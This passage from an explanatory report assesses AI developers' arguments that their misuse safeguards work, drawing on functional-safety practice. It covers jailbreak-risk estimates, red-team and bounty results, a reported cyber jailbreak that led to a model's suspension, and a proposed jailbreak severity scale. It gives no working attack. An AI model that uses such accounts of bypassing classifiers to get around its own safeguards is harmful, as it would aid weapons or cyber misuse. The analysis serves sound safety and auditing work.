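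The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same whether or not a jailbreak is available. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected to a similar calculation because attacks might increase sharply once they became profitable. If a free jailbreak tripled the attempts in the invented example from 50 to 150, expected harm would be 150 and uplift would be 145 instead of 45. Attackers' behaviour can also change in the developer's favour. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, attackers search less when defences make a jailbreak less rewarding, and some don't search at all. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* treats the attacker's willingness as a separate factor, alongside capability and damage, which at least makes a developer think about how it might change.

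The paper's baseline also shifts, from a world with no AI assistant in its definitions to one in which only this particular assistant is missing in its summary. In 2026 those worlds are very different, because the cost of jailbreaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold, according to FAR.AI. If a poorly protected rival already gives attackers a 0.7 per cent chance of success, the baseline harm in the example is 35, and a safeguarded assistant at 0.4 per cent adds no harm above that baseline. Every developer could make the same argument by citing its rivals. A no-AI baseline avoids this problem, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely measure what people could achieve with ordinary tools such as a web search.

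### Harm that takes only a few answers

The argument works best when the attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the safeguards then have many chances to slow the attacker down and the developer has time to react. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the case is hard to make when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. In the invented example, an attacker who needs three answers needs only one jailbreak that works for one day. Nightly updates and a one-month response don't stop this attacker, so the whole case depends on how long the first jailbreak takes.

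Some cyberattacks fit this description, since a single working exploit may be enough. Cyber misuse also has many routes to harm, so it is hard to write a representative set of requests. The paper suggests testing with tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If users can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the others. The developer would have to support that inference with experiments or expert judgement. The gap between biological and other misuse in the AI Security Institute's tests is a reason for caution, since an effort curve for one set of requests may be useless for another.

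For harm that happens faster than a developer can respond, the authors leave a solution to future work, but they point to protection outside the assistant. Better-defended infrastructure would reduce the damage from a successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds. A developer could represent either effect by lowering *D* or the success curves in the uplift model.

### Safeguard safety cases since May 2025

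The AI Security Institute (AISI) expected other developers and researchers to adapt the example to their own circumstances, with stricter thresholds or different attackers. Little of that work is public. AISI's red-team blog had entries up to 23 November 2026 but no later safety case for misuse safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring documents modelled on safety cases and ways to estimate the remaining risk using safeguard tests. Developers have also published evidence about their own safeguards. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged the material from OpenAI and Anthropic to be decent evidence but "not a full valid safety case".

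Work on the risk calculation has advanced further than work on the argument as a whole. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses much the same inputs as the uplift model, including the frequency of attempts, the damage per success and a baseline with little or no AI. It divides an attack into steps, each with its own chance of success. It also uses ranges instead of single guesses and carries the uncertainty through to the final figure, which would help with the experts' disagreements. Because its evidence about AI comes from indicators of what a model can do, such as benchmark scores, a developer could use the method to estimate p_pre but would still need a red team to measure *E*(*r*).

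## Checking the safeguard arguments that developers publish

Developers rarely publish a complete safety case like the one by Clymer and colleagues. A new model usually comes with a launch post, a system card (a long document of test results) and a reference to the company's general safety framework, and the argument for the safeguards is spread across all three. A reader can check the argument with six questions, each of which has a rough counterpart in a plant, though the pairing is an interpretation.

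| Question | Counterpart in a plant | Example of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm does the argument cover? | The hazard | "Weapons", when the classifier covers only one kind |
| Which attacker does it assume? | The source of demands | "Bad actors" |
| What did the developer measure? | A test of the installed safety function | Scores for what the model can do |
| What counts as enough? | The required SIL | "Robust" |
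| Who outside the company tested it? | An independent assessor | Outsiders who tested something else |
| What event would withdraw the claim? | More failures than the design assumed | "We will keep monitoring" |

The same questions apply to several companies because their frameworks have much in common. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own.

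### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed these protections, though it had not established that it did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures, and the longer *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that they are sufficient.

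The harm in question is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but according to a footnote, the new classifiers initially covered only biological ones. Anthropic kept its detailed scenarios secret to avoid encouraging misuse, so outsiders can't check whether it chose the right ones. It did set a fixed baseline. It counts only harm beyond what attackers could do with the tools of 2023, so it can't excuse its own model by citing a poorly protected rival.

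The assumed attacker has a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic provisionally left out attackers who could get a useful plan in one short session, and acknowledged that it was not confident about how likely such attackers were.

The main evidence from human testers was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got the system to answer all eight. But the challenge used an earlier system with larger classifiers, which blocked more legitimate requests than Anthropic would accept in production. Anthropic warned that the deployed system might be less robust.

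Automated tests of the newer classifiers partly address this concern. The newer system blocked 98.3 per cent of attacks saved from an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1 per cent for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. In another test it blocked 99.7 per cent of 10,000 prompts, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all the prompts were built from jailbreaks that Anthropic already knew and 25 biology questions.

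Anthropic's standard for sufficient safeguards was that they put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. It set no numerical target because it lacked solid statistics for estimating the risk of an AI-assisted attack. Its policy also doesn't specify how many hours of red-teaming are required or what result would count as a failure.

### One day in five to ten

Anthropic published one forecast, in which it expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on 10–20% of days or fewer.

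When a safety function sometimes breaks and gets repaired, engineers calculate its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) as the share of time it is out of action. If we treat the forecast the same way and assume that a public jailbreak always works when it is available, the safeguard has a PFD of 0.1 to 0.2 against an attacker who relies on public jailbreaks. That is too high even for SIL 1.

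Whether that is good enough depends on the attacker's project. A public jailbreak would be available on 6 to 12 days out of 60, which is enough for an attacker who can save up questions but not for one whose questions arise during laboratory work. The argument therefore relies heavily on the assumption that attackers need continuous guidance.

Anthropic also expected jailbreaks to make the answers worse. That was reasonable for the models it had tested, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this decline in quality offers less protection with more capable models.

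The answers to the last two questions are mixed. The consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio advised on the threats. Outsiders also attacked the safeguards, through a bounty that Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that organizes such programmes. But Anthropic names no outsider who judged whether the whole argument was sound.

Anthropic lists developments that would prompt a review, such as public universal jailbreaks or leaked credentials from exempt customers. If one of them could materially weaken the argument, a company officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. However, Anthropic describes the possible responses as examples, not commitments. Its policy requires it to "prespecify empirical evidence" that risk remains acceptable, but the list sets no thresholds. If public jailbreaks were available one day in three, a reader could not tell whether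 the claim had failed or only needed review.

### What 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak shows

Developers often report how long testers worked without finding a universal jailbreak as evidence that their safeguards work. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bounty in which testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding one.

If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, the rule of three would apply to hours as it does to tests. With 95 per cent confidence, testers like these would find fewer than 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, so finding one would take them more than about 330 hours on average. This bound applies to one version of the safeguards and one set of target questions. It is not a bound on how often narrower jailbreaks work, or on how often the model answers a harmful request.

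The assumption of equal hours is also doubtful. In the earlier public challenge, the four people who answered all eight questions each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and averaged 50. We can use those results to estimate how often 1,000 hours of testing would have missed the weakness in that system.

| How the 1,000 hours are divided | Share of testers able to succeed | Chance of finding nothing |
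|---|---|---|
| 100 people for 10 hours each | Any | Close to 100% |
| 20 people for 50 hours each | 4 in 339 | About 79% |
| 20 people for 50 hours each | 1 in 10 | About 12% |

In the first row, nobody works long enough to match the fastest of the four. In the second, the most likely reason for finding nothing is that none of the 20 testers has the necessary skill. The third shows how much difference better recruitment could make. The calculation is rough, since some of the 339 probably gave up early and might have succeeded with more time, while some capable testers would need more than 50 hours. Still, a total of 1,000 hours means little unless the developer also reports how many people took part, how long each worked and how they had performed on other systems.

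Test conditions can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is. Participants in the public challenge learned from an automated grader how much of the required detail each answer contained. A real attacker would not get this feedback, and successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of it to answer the sixth question.

The size of the reward also matters, because a tester could sell a jailbreak to a black-market buyer who offered more, and report nothing. Anthropic's 2025 bounty paid up to $26,000, or $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. Anthropic recognized the risk of such sales and planned to watch for them.

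The safeguards around Fable 5 changed soon after launch, so the bounty result from before the launch cannot be assumed to apply to later versions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported a claimed jailbreak within days of the launch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a new classifier that was in place by 1 July, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed the biology rules in August.

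### The system card for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 covers two main kinds of misuse. For chemical and biological weapons, it mostly reports what the model can do. Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5 and judged the remaining catastrophic risk to be "low, but still not negligible".

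Anthropic refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning, but that report covers its models as of 15 July, before Fable 5.1 came out. An auditor therefore has to read both documents and check whether the older reasoning still applies. The *Risk Report* also lists a change to Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so two models that Anthropic judged below the threshold at different times may not have met the same test.

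For cyber misuse, the system card does report tests of the safeguards and names the outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 74 hours shows only that such testers would need more than about 25 hours on average to find one.

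Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that all 11 contained only requests its policy allows. Yet four of them ended with a working exploit, with the critical steps supplied by a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1, but it reports no test of this.

None of the 11 was a failure if the safeguard is meant to block forbidden requests, but four may have been if it is meant to keep the model from contributing to a working exploit. A reader needs to know which definition the developer chose before testing began, because the developer had an interest in the outcome and made the final decision.

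Two other companies found little. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. If the harmful questions were independent and representative, the failure rate on such questions against that attacker is probably below about 3 per cent.

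METR, a nonprofit evaluator, also contributed to the system card, but it assessed whether the model could automate AI research. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. A respected organization's involvement in a system card is evidence about the safeguards only if that organization tested them.

On cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A serious jailbreak below that severity would be consistent with this conclusion.

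Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher biology threshold, but asked what result would have reached it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Without a limit set in advance, nobody outside the company can tell whether an estimate of 20 days would have crossed the threshold.

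### OpenAI's argument for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, calls GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

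OpenAI relies partly on restricting access. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, GPT-6 Astra could initially help with defensive tasks such as secure code review, while its safeguards blocked exploit creation. OpenAI planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also described a system that monitors the model's reasoning during agentic work and alerts a security team, which can interrupt risky activity.

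The most prominent test results measure the model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. These scores indicate how serious a safeguard failure could be, but they do not measure how often the block on exploit creation fails. OpenAI also said that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test the model's capabilities, which is different from attacking its safeguards.

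The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't quantify "sufficiently". It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to several conditions. An auditor should therefore ask what could lead the developer to weaken its standard, as well as what would lead it to withdraw its claim that the safeguards are sufficient.

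The argument can also change after launch. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. These agents give users a new way to reach the model, so a reader should check which safeguard tests cover them.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind's process looks the most like functional safety. The contents page of its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists steps for assessing inherent risk, mitigating it, assessing the residual risk and deciding whether to accept it. IEC 61508 follows much the same order, although Google DeepMind does not appear to make the comparison. Version 3.1, from April 2026, covers misuse for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

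When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels for misuse, Google DeepMind (2025) improves the safeguards step by step and prepares a safety case. A corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release, according to ConductAtlas, so the approval is internal. Google gave the AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, but early access alone does not show that anyone tested the safeguards.

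*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* left open how to estimate overall risk from red-team effort, and the November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro did not settle the question. In that report, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from CBRN misuse "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or empirical data, and used them to decide which scenarios deserved the most attention. That is a sensible use of rough figures, but it does not show that a safeguard has reduced the risk enough.

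### The answers side by side

The table summarizes the four arguments. The Google DeepMind column combines its framework with the Gemini 3 Pro report.

| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | CBRN weapons, with classifiers for biology first | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Mainly cyberattacks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
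| Attacker | Basic technical background, weeks or months of questions | The same for known weapons; no set skill or budget for cyber | Users outside the vetted programmes | Scenarios from literature, case studies and experts |
| Main evidence | Red-teaming of earlier classifiers, automated tests | Outside and automated attacks on cyber safeguards | Capability tests, access limits, monitoring | Threat scenarios, uncertain harm estimates |
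| What is enough | "Significant obstacles" | No critical cyber jailbreak; low catastrophic risk from weapons | Risk sufficiently minimized | Risk reduced to a manageable level |
| Outside testing | Bounty participants and unnamed partners | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | Agencies and safety organizations, for capabilities | Early access for the AI Security Institute |
| What would withdraw the claim | Review triggers without levels | No event named for cyber | No specific failure level | No specific failure level |
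| Reason for release | Universal jailbreaks are now much harder to find | Flagged cyber requests go to a weaker model; weapons risk is low | Stronger protections and limited access | An approved safety case |

None of the three companies appears to state a numerical failure target for its misuse safeguards. Anthropic's reason is serious, since any target would be partly arbitrary without reliable figures for the demand rate and the tolerable accident rate.

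A developer could still set a target for something it can observe. Anthropic could have turned its forecast into a commitment, for instance by promising to restrict the model if highly effective universal jailbreaks were public on more than one day in ten over three months. Outsiders could check such a commitment after release, but it would miss jailbreaks that attackers kept private, and meeting it would not show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

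Without such a target, the decision to release rests on a judgement that the safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use". In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that strong safeguards allowed it to offer Fable to all users. If the safeguards are the reason for the release, evidence that they no longer work is a reason to reconsider it, and the developer should say in advance how much evidence would lead it to do so.

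## Judging the severity of a reported jailbreak

In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. The order apparently followed a single reported jailbreak. No agreed standard existed for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify such a step, so Anthropic proposed one when the model returned.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) logged the cut-off in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, using a script that sent the model a message about once a minute.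 The replies stopped at 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique.

The order came after Amazon researchers reported the bypass described earlier, in which Fable 5 found several software vulnerabilities and wrote one exploit demonstration. When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration.

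If these tests are right, the answers in the report gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests tell us less about the technique itself, because a task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to show whether the same bypass would unlock abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have. To find out, a tester would have to try the bypass on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no such abilities, but did not describe a test like this.

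Anthropic also described the behaviour as routine defensive work. That description suits the vulnerability findings better than the exploit code. Anthropic itself lists exploit development as a high-risk cybersecurity use that the classifiers are supposed to block.

### What rests on Anthropic's word

Much of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how the episode looked.

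| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5 ended on 12 June | Anthropic's announcement and Willison's log |
| The government acted because of a jailbreak | Anthropic's understanding of the government's reasons |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic's tests, with the models named |
| Government researchers rated the safeguards highly | Anthropic's summary of their view |

The government's reasons are the least clear part. In the statement Willison quotes, Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details" of the national security concern, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. No fuller official explanation appears to be public. Officials may have known something Anthropic did not, or they may have misjudged an ordinary finding.

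Press reports add little independent evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* repeats the comparison with weaker models but names Anthropic as its source. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole, not the Amazon bypass specifically. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but Anthropic did not attribute that figure to CAISI.

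Few outside experts seem to have seen the Amazon report. Resilient Cyber mentions one, Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and talked on a podcast about reviewing parts of the report. Willison, relying only on Anthropic's statement, called the directive "nuts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more worried about such jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they cite the shutdown as an example of why narrow jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous, though they call this one "alleged". But the shutdown only shows how the government reacted, which is not evidence of what an attacker could have done.

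### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute was hard to settle because developers and governments had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. In early July 2026, it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale's five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before.

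A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences if misused | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | Many targets or types of attack | A single vulnerability |
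| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain also depends on how reliable the output is. If the model produces many supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which are real, the score falls, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

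The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Without this exception, a useless jailbreak could still get points for being broad, easy and public. The exception makes sense if we think of risk as a product, because a factor of zero makes the whole product zero.

The provisional level is a floor. Graders may raise it if they think the points understate the real danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic lists several grounds for raising it:

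- A single output is severe enough to need a response of its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no fix available in the near term.
- The jailbreak is much worse in combination with other known weaknesses.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

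Discoverability and ease of weaponization roughly match the two phases in ENISA's method for smartcards, finding an attack and repeating it. They also share a weakness of that method. A secret jailbreak that anyone could use in minutes gets no points for discoverability, so its total will rise if somebody leaks it. The developer therefore has to grade it again after a leak, or raise the level in advance because a leak seems likely.

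### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain by imagining someone jailbreaking an AI model and getting it to find Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a component that many programs use to record their activity.

In two versions of the example, this happens in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives the attacker a capability unavailable elsewhere, so its severity is high. In the third version, the model does the same thing today, when the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

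Oracle rates the vulnerability's severity 10.0 out of 10 because an attacker can take over the affected software through a network without logging in. An attacker who finds an unpatched server today could still do this, but they don't need a jailbroken model to learn about the flaw.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the Amazon bypass would also score at or near zero on capability gain. That score depends on which existing tools the grader uses for comparison. Anthropic includes vulnerability scanners, public exploit software and other, weaker AI models. It is less clear whether a grader should count a rival's model that an attacker must jailbreak first. If so, one company's poor safeguards lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at every other company, much as they lower measured uplift when the baseline includes rivals' models.

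General progress has a similar effect. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns that what counts as an advanced cyber capability today may become commonplace defensive practice. That is a good reason to update the baseline, but if several developers release equally dangerous models within a few months, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little beyond the others, even though attackers are much better off than before. A developer could report one score against the current baseline and another against a fixed date. Anthropic used a fixed date when it measured the risk from Claude Opus 4 against the tools available in 2023.

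### Failures that add no risk

The Amazon bypass counts as a failure under the classifiers' specification, even if it added almost no risk. Plant engineers have less need to separate failure from risk. They identify the hazard before setting a target for the safety function, so the stakes are roughly the same whenever the pressure vessel's inlet stays open at high pressure. A misuse safeguard handles requests whose answers range from worthless to catastrophic, so the consequences of its failures vary just as widely.

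Ranking two assistants by their number of failures can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose a CJS-1 jailbreak has a severity of 1 and each further level is five times as severe as the one before, so CJS-4 has a severity of 125. Anthropic gives no such figures, and the counts below are invented.

| | CJS-0 | CJS-1 | CJS-4 | Total failures | Total severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 25 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
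| Assistant B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 126 |

Assistant A has 15 times as many failures as B but only about 4 per cent of the severity. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) has the same limitation as a count of failures when the test requests differ in how dangerous their answers would be. It can show how often the safeguard fails, but someone has to weight the failures by severity before it is much use for judging harm.

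Developers should still record harmless failures. Engineers repair a shutdown valve found stuck during a test because the fault would matter in a real emergency. A CJS-0 jailbreak likewise shows that someone can get past the classifier, and the same weakness might let through a more harmful request.

A jailbreak's score can also rise later. If the developer puts the same classifier around a more capable model, the old bypass may unlock abilities that no other tool offers. A CJS-0 rating from June therefore doesn't justify ignoring the same technique when the next model comes out.

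### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

Anthropic borrowed the idea of a common score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry has used for nearly two decades. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, CVSS scores run from 0.0 to 10.0 and are grouped as none, low, medium, high and critical. CJS uses the same names for its levels.

The two systems treat time differently. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* puts the lasting properties of a vulnerability in a *Base* group, those that change over time in a *Threat* group, and those that depend on the user's systems in an *Environmental* group. If nobody supplies threat or environmental information, scoring uses the worst case for both.

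| | CVSS 4.0 | CJS draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A vulnerability in software | A technique for getting past an AI model's safeguards |
| Lasting properties | Scored separately | Mixed with changing ones |
| Changes over time | Threat group | Capability gain and discoverability |
| The user's own systems | Environmental group | No separate axis |

Log4Shell's 10.0 is a base score under the older CVSS version 3.1, so it stays the same after everyone knows about the flaw. A CJS level goes out of date sooner, so a published level needs a date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison.

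Resilient Cyber considers the missing information about the user's systems a serious gap. A jailbreak that is a minor nuisance in a customer service chatbot could be very dangerous in an agent that can change a company's production systems. A grader could raise the CJS level for the agent, but the company running the agent might be the only one that knows what it can access.

A severity score also doesn't show whether attackers are using a weakness. The vulnerability community developed a separate system, EPSS, to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of EPSS, and one would be hard to build because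 a successful jailbreak can look like an ordinary conversation.

Anthropic's planned response takes active use into account. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. A developer would want to act well before a jailbreak reaches that stage, so the plan for CJS-2 and CJS-3 findings probably matters more in practice.

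### When developers grade their own failures

A developer that grades its own jailbreaks has reason to prefer low severity scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. They also say that companies use unpublished grading rules that differ between developers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and he reports that developers contest the severity of its findings despite those contacts.

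These critics have interests of their own. FAR.AI's work is finding jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper has reported them to companies, and researchers get more credit for severe findings than for trivial ones. These interests are a reason to have an independent grader judge severity instead of accepting the finder's score.

The rule that graders can raise a level but not lower it helps a little, because it stops a developer from calculating CJS-3 and then explaining it away. But a developer can still choose low scores on the four axes, and a zero for capability gain determines the result regardless of the other scores. In the Amazon case, the capability gain score would depend on Anthropic's own comparison. Anyone repeating that comparison would need the details of Amazon's report as well as the names of the models.

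Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS framework and want other developers to join it. They propose that an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's grade. If the developer overrules the expert, its leadership should have to approve the decision, and the override should appear in published statistics. In the longer term they want an outside clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. They model the clearinghouse on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988.

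Severity ratings for software vulnerabilities already get some outside checks. NIST, which runs the US vulnerability database, compares submitted CVSS ratings with those of its own analysts. For one vulnerability from 2021, the submitter and NIST disagreed on at least three ratings, including whether an attack needs user action. Publishing such disagreements lets others see where the score depends on judgement, though it doesn't prove that anyone was biased.

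Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5 allows people outside the company to judge a jailbreak's severity too. It doesn't pay for reports, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is much more restrictive. Other companies may not grade a reported jailbreak at all. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

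Governments could grade the severity of jailbreaks, but outsiders might not be able to check those grades either. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring the capabilities of leading models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced its framework for evaluating these models in August but did not publish it. If officials judge a jailbreak against a secret baseline, the developer may be unable to tell why they consider it severe. Anthropic had already complained of this in June.

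### Proposals since July

Anthropic called the July version an early draft. The most visible later proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of the CJS axes, which suggests the companies are converging on similar criteria. No other developer appears to have published CJS scores for jailbreaks of its own models.

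0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses different criteria to score each technique from 0 to 10. The number of companies and models affected accounts for 40 per cent of the score, and the other 60 per cent depends on how many subjects the technique works for and how dangerous the answers are. The formula has no separate term for what people can already do with other tools. A jailbreak that worked on every model tested would get 4 points for that alone, but it would get no points on the CJS scale if existing tools could do the same. The 0DIN score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and CJS is more useful for judging how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities.

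Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to maintain the standard, because people would distrust one run by AI developers just as they would distrust a vulnerability score run by software vendors. It favours OWASP, a security organization whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8. Its author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation is not neutral. The Frontier Model Forum could get more developers to use the same scale, but it is an industry body, so its members would be writing the rules for grading jailbreaks of their own models.

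## Patching a safeguard and testing it again

A developer that confirms a serious jailbreak has to change the safeguard, which makes some of the old test results out of date. Functional safety engineers are wary of any change to a protective system because it may introduce a new fault. Security teams worry more about leaving a known weakness open, since attackers may already be using it.

### How IEC 61508 controls a change

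IEC (1997) set out the sequence in clause 7.16 of a draft of Part 1, a year before the first edition. A modification starts only with an authorized request, which lists the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Engineers then carry out an *impact analysis* of how the change would affect functional safety during and after the work. The analysis must cover other changes in progress, and permission to go ahead depends on its results. If the change affects functional safety, the engineers return to an appropriate phase of the *safety life cycle*, the standard's sequence of stages from first concept to decommissioning, and repeat every later phase. They also keep a dated record of the request, the analysis and the renewed tests.

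Clause 7.8 of Part 3 covers changes to software. In its template for assessors using the 2010 edition, The 61508 Association (2023) asks for evidence that the developer has a process for testing the changed modules and any others they affect, revalidating the complete system, and running *regression tests*, which check that whatever worked before still works. The developer must also be able to rebuild earlier versions. The draft third edition of Part 3 from IEC (2025) still has a clause 7.8 on software modification.

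According to Lundteigen, even a new setpoint, such as a different trip pressure, may require engineers to go back and revise the hazard and risk assessment. A classifier's threshold is also a single number, but changing it affects which requests the classifier blocks in every subject it covers.

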